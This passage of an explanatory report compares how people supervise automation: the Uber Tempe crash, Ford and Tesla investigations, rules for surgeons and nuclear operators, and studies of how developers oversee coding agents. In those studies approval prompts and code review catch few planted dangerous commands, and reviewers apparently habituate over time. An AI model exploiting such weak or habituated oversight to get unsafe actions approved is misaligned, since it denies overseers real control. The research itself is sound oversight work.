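
Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, so the delay could help only an operator who had already seen the danger. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Here it could not, so the system did not brake hard to soften the impact.

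The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away, with the pedestrian in plain view under the streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. At the braking rate the police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so a driver could have started braking as late as roughly 2.7 seconds after the curve. The average takeover time for Level 2 systems in the meta-analysis was 2.14 seconds, which would have left about half a second to spare.

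The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. She had completed three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times in automated mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to a request to take over, but the hazard came without one, and she was not watching for it.

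The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching a television show is more deliberate than checking a gauge too rarely, but she may have felt safe doing it after 73 trips on which the car mostly drove itself.

### What Uber had left out

Uber required operators to hover their hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, much as pilots guard the controls. The company had few other safeguards if an operator failed to do so.

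Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its standard system's response to 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

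Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the second person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, put two people in each car. The second person's official job was to record events, but they would surely have noticed if the driver was watching a television show.

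The cars also had cameras pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators on video breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The company knew months before the crash that some operators were using their phones, but it still moved to one person per car. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

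The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Test drivers and ordinary buyers

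Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had restored Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay and changed how it supervised its operators. Little of this applies to someone who buys a Level 2 car in the United States, as the last column of the table shows.

| | Uber operator before the crash | Uber operator from December 2018 | Private buyer |
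|---|---|---|---|
| Training | At least three weeks, with written and driving tests | At least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction before operating a test car, and both tests | No federal requirement |
| People watching the road | One | Two | Often one |
| Check on attention | Video that supervisors rarely reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime and reports to a supervisor | Sensor or camera that warns the driver |
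| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 | No limit |

Uber sold the division in a deal it announced in December 2020. As these measures illustrate, a company that employs its drivers can select, test, watch and dismiss them, while a carmaker can do almost none of this with its customers.

US states have different rules for companies that test automated cars. At the time of the crash, Arizona did not require an application for tests with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require one that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that NHTSA make companies submit safety assessments, which were voluntary. California has required permits since 2014. Its rules have required operators to have training in the technology and its limits, a nearly clean driving record over three years, and no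 drink-driving conviction in the previous ten. They do not set a minimum number of hours supervising automation.

A reasonable argument for treating the two groups differently is that a test car runs unfinished software that its developers expect to fail, while a car on sale should behave unexpectedly far less often. But the private driver has weaker supervision, and a more reliable system makes complacency more likely.

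### Crashes in supervised cars

Two crashes in early 2024 show what can happen when a private driver stops watching. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at night. The crashes killed three people. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

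| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph, in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph, in a 45 mph work zone |
| What the Ford driver was doing | Looking repeatedly at the car's central screen | Driving while impaired, and probably using a phone |
| Vehicle ahead | Changed lanes quickly to avoid the stopped car | Swerved around the stopped cars |
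| Weakness in the driver monitoring | Brief glances at the road reset the distraction timer | The camera could mistake looking at a raised phone for looking at the road |

In both cases a vehicle just ahead swerved moments before the impact, which would have warned an attentive driver that something was in the lane. The cars had cameras to monitor the driver's gaze, but a driver could satisfy the system without paying attention. The NTSB concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not have handled the circumstances either, so the driver was the only real protection against a stopped vehicle.

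The NTSB found that the drivers in both crashes relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and for not requiring them to use the car's speed-limiting assistance. CBT News reports that the agency thought both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

A crash with the automation switched on may have a different cause. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives the preliminary finding that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car's data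 are therefore consistent with the driver's statement, but the finding does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Pilots at Moscow and Nagoya also overpowered an automatic system that was still engaged, although in those cases the autopilot was opposing their inputs.

Other investigations concern what the software does and whether it gives the driver enough warning. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving on, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reprints a story from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated a separate inquiry into 3.2 million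 Teslas, over concerns that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. A driver has little time to stop a car from running a red light, because it may seem about to stop until it is too late to brake.

Since 2016 the agency has also opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was on. About two dozen people died in these crashes. These counts alone do not show whether supervised automation is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving, because they do not account for how many miles people drive with the system on. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes and in how many they report, so NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

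### Rules on takeover time and driver monitoring

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is United Nations Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, though it can act sooner in an emergency or after a severe failure.

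Ten seconds agrees with one of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss. Another review considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. The driver who took 25.7 seconds would have exceeded both figures, but the regulation does not require every driver to respond in time, because the car can stop itself. In this respect, a Level 3 car is more like fail-operational autoland than a fail-passive system, which leaves the pilot to take over.

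UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires cars with supervised systems to check whether the driver is paying attention and to warn a driver who looks away for about five seconds. The European Union separately requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026. Above 50 kilometres per hour (31 mph), the warning must come once the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds.

The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB finished its BlueCruise investigation in March 2026. The NTSB asked for stronger federal standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction, and mandatory recording of crash data. It noted that the European New Car Assessment Programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already use more demanding tests, although these are for safety ratings and are not legally required.

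The Tempe timings give a rough idea of what such warnings could achieve. The operator's last look down began about six seconds before impact. A five-second warning would have sounded about one second before impact, when she looked up without one. A 3.5-second warning would have left her a little over a second to start braking in time to stop, which is less than most drivers need. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and 16 of those glances lasted less than three seconds. A timer that restarts whenever the operator looks back at the road would have missed all 16. A system that added the glances together could have warned her, or her supervisor, well before the pedestrian stepped into the road.

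## Experience rules in surgery, nuclear plants and software agents

A surgeon usually needs a hospital's permission to operate with a robot, and a reactor operator needs a federal licence, but a programmer needs no qualification to use a software agent on a company's code.

### Case numbers in robotic surgery

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the instruments copy those movements inside the patient. This is closer to flying by hand than to supervising an autopilot, so each operation gives the surgeon practice at the skill the patient depends on. The number of operations is therefore a more reasonable measure of experience than a pilot's hours on autopilot.

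Each hospital sets its own experience requirement for robotic surgery. According to *Robotic Surgery*, a note from the malpractice insurer MedPro, there is no universal approach to training surgeons or to credentialing, which is how a hospital decides who is qualified. Across 42 US hospitals, most policies relied on a set number of proctored operations, in which an experienced surgeon observes the newcomer. The number averaged about three and ranged from one to ten.

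Some hospitals let surgeons qualify for robotic surgery in several ways. Under a 2019 policy at Stony Brook Medicine in New York, surgeons who learned robotic surgery in their specialist training must have done at least 30 operations as the primary surgeon. Those already in independent practice must have done at least ten robotic operations in the past year. Surgeons new to the robot must take a course and observe three operations. All of them must already have permission to do the same procedure by conventional methods.

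Hospitals may also require recent practice. At Deaconess Hospital, surgeons need 20 robotic operations every two years to renew their privileges. Those with three to 19 must complete one under a proctor, and those with fewer than three must start the process again.

Learning-curve studies plot results such as operating time or complications against the number of operations a surgeon has done. Operating time often levels off after a few dozen robotic operations, but other results can take much longer to improve. In 2007, Andrew Vickers and colleagues studied nearly 7,800 men who had conventional prostate surgery. They estimated that signs of cancer returned within five years in about 18 percent of patients whose surgeon had done 10 such operations, compared with about 11 percent of patients whose surgeon had done 250. Better surgeons may attract more patients, so practice may not explain the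 whole difference.

Three proctored operations can reveal a surgeon who is clearly not ready, but they are far too few to show that a surgeon has stopped improving. A hospital could hardly require 250 proctored operations, because those would also be performed on patients. *The current state of surgeon credentialing in the robotic era* proposes a partial solution, which is to require minimum simulator scores, based on expert performance, before a surgeon's first live operation at the console.

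Specialists have also tried to agree on common standards. For *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing*, organisers invited 28 experts and drew up 91 possible criteria. They kept only the criteria with at least 80 percent support in each of three survey rounds. ISE's *Robotic Surgery* describes the resulting programme, which covers prior training, measured performance and continued monitoring. Agreement among experts would make hospitals more consistent, but it does not show which threshold protects patients.

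### Licensing nuclear operators

In a nuclear control room, automatic systems do much of the work, and the crew may go years without seeing a serious fault. US operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that is valid only for a particular facility, so it is narrower than a pilot's qualification on an aircraft type. A senior operator may use the controls and direct other licensed operators.

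The NRC's Part 55 rules, in the eCFR, require applicants to complete the plant's training and pass a written examination and an operating test. Before applying, they must also make at least five significant control changes that affect the reactor's power or chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator modelled on its control room. The operating test covers normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, including how the applicant responds to alarms.

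Part 55 does not set a minimum number of years at a plant, but NRC guidance has included experience requirements. In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the agency called for three months of training on shift as an extra person in the control room. It also wanted applicants for a senior licence to have four years of power plant experience, though education could replace part of this.

To stay active, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Those who fall behind must spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction before they can work independently again. All operators take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. The NRC's (2025) paperwork on the rules lists these tests among the records the agency may collect.

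Unlike the 100-hour rule for airline captains, the nuclear rules require operators to demonstrate their skills as well as log some hours. This matters most for rare faults, because an operator could work 2,000 hours a year for a decade without seeing a major loss of cooling water, while a simulator can produce one in an afternoon.

A simulator can test only the faults programmed into it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, licensed operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. The presidential commission found that their training simulator was not set up to reproduce the conditions they faced. Operators also know when they are being tested, and airline pilots in the experiment by Casner and colleagues handled familiar emergencies worse when they came unexpectedly.

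All US plants follow the same basic licensing rules, so researchers have no untested operators for comparison. The rules may also change. NRC (2026) slides from February listed Part 55 among the regulations under revision, with a proposal expected in April.

### How users supervise a coding agent

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that can edit files, run commands and test its own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the company's agent, Claude Code. When Anthropic collected the data, the default settings required the user to approve each action.

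The study measures two kinds of supervision, manual approval and interruption. A session has full auto-approve if the agent can act without any manual approval. An interruption occurs when the user stops the agent during a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
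|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20 percent, for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40 percent, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5 percent, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9 percent |

Experienced users of software agents are more likely to turn on auto-approve, which removes the check before each action, but they also step in more often while the agent is working. Users don't have to qualify for auto-approve and can turn it on in their first session.

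From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans start by default with an automated check that allows or blocks each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many new users therefore no longer start by approving every step, so the February figures may not describe how they learn to supervise the agent.

### Skilled monitoring or complacency

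Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each step in advance to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. If experienced users had just stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less often.

But an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 percent share is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or corrections rose from about 1.6 to 2.9 percent of turns as all interruptions rose from 5 to 9 percent.

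The total number of interventions may not have risen. When a new user rejects an action at an approval prompt, this also stops the agent but does not count as an interruption. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have supervised it differently from the start.

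Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, gives better evidence that skill matters. A language model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand and judged whether the session succeeded. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices achieved this kind of success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent.

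These results held when Anthropic compared similar tasks of similar value, but the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was the user correcting the agent more often than the reverse, which is also more likely when a session is going well. The study measured knowledge of the task rather than time with the tool. Someone with 750 sessions can still be a novice at a particular task, so the results support requiring knowledge of the work more than requiring a number of sessions.

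Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is weak evidence of complacency, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of the requests were bad.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

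The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent is a difference between groups of people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been in more of a hurry. Anthropic also used the results to argue for its automated check. Still, testers caught only 13.6 percent of the obvious dangers, which makes approval prompts look like a weak safeguard. The published results do not compare testers by experience with coding agents, so they cannot show whether the problem grows over months of use.

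In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over a longer period as they repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on open-source projects. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent from the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

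Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because people who approved more also commented less. But that pattern would also appear if the agents' code had improved, since reviewers would find fewer problems to comment on. The study did not measure code quality directly, so it cannot rule this out.

A survey suggests that developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not always take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. An action such as deleting data may leave no trace in the finished code, so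 a later code review could miss it.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey cannot show what caused the difference.

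The same developer may stop an agent that has misunderstood the task, then approve a dangerous command without reading it. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans submitted for their approval but only 3 percent of permission requests, which suggests that they save their attention for the larger decisions. This fits *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which found that developers begin supervising as early as configuration and planning. However, an agent following a good plan can still issue a bad command partway through.

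Approval and interruption rates don't measure how many errors users missed, so they can't settle the question. A better test would plant harmless but realistic faults in the ordinary work of new and experienced users and compare the share each group caught.

### Novices and experts checking AI advice

Medical researchers have shown people wrong advice to see who follows it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

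| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

The groups performed almost equally well when the advice was right, so experience made a clear difference only when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. Radiologists using a more reliable system might do worse on such cases, since people in the complacency experiments caught fewer failures as reliability rose.

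In other medical experiments, wrong AI output also affected less experienced people more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63 to 23 percent, while the ratings of very experienced readers did not change. Only nine people took part. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers.

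These specialists had experience of reading scans, which they could do without the AI, so their experience was more like hand-flying than like hours spent watching an autopilot. The experiments therefore support the idea that people supervise a machine better if they can do its job themselves.

Expertise can also make people reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, novices followed wrong AI suggestions more often than experienced tutors did, but they were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right and the tutors sometimes overruled it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public. The cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent, but the cadets did not seem any more willing to accept correct advice.

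Whether this scepticism helps depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If an AI gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 10 are wrong, someone who accepts them all makes 10 errors. An expert who catches half of the wrong ones but rejects 1 percent of the correct ones makes about 15. On an approach to land, the expert would still be the better supervisor, because an unnecessary go-around takes a few minutes and some fuel, while a missed failure can kill people.

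The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to fix wrong AI suggestions if the correction took extra effort. An experience requirement would not remove that problem, but an interface that made corrections easier might.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human supervision directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

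- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum hours, cases or years of experience for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the same qualities, but sets no test for them.

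These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before the first were due to start in August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and education. They start in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, according to another law firm, Steptoe.

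The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes and runs code. Aviation has separate safety rules, but Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* require officials to take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, when writing certain rules on AI safety components in aircraft.

### Hours, cases, tests or nothing

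| Who supervises or operates | What the rules count | Evidence for that choice |
|---|---|---|
| US airline captains new to a type | 100 hours in command, partly replaceable by landings | The FAA's judgment about familiarity, without published data for the number |
| Robotic surgeons | Usually a few proctored operations, with a different number at each hospital | Results improve with practice, but over many more operations than most hospitals require |
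| US reactor operators | Examinations, simulator tests and recent shifts | Tests show how operators handle faults that the simulator can reproduce |
| Users of coding agents | Nothing | Knowledge of the task goes with better results, while the benefit of time with the tool is unclear |
| Overseers under the EU AI Act | Competence and training, with no set amount | Experts resist wrong advice better in experiments, but still follow much of it |

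Counting cases makes most sense in surgery, because every operation exercises the skill the hospital wants to assess. Hours are a weaker measure of whether a supervisor can catch a rare fault. The nuclear approach suits that problem better, but it requires expensive simulators and only covers faults that someone has anticipated.

For coding agents, a minimum number of sessions would be hard to justify, because the users with the most sessions are the most likely to have turned off approvals. A test would take less effort. A company could occasionally show its developers a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers, and give more freedom to those who reliably reject it. As with test drivers, an employer could enforce such a rule more easily than the company selling the product.
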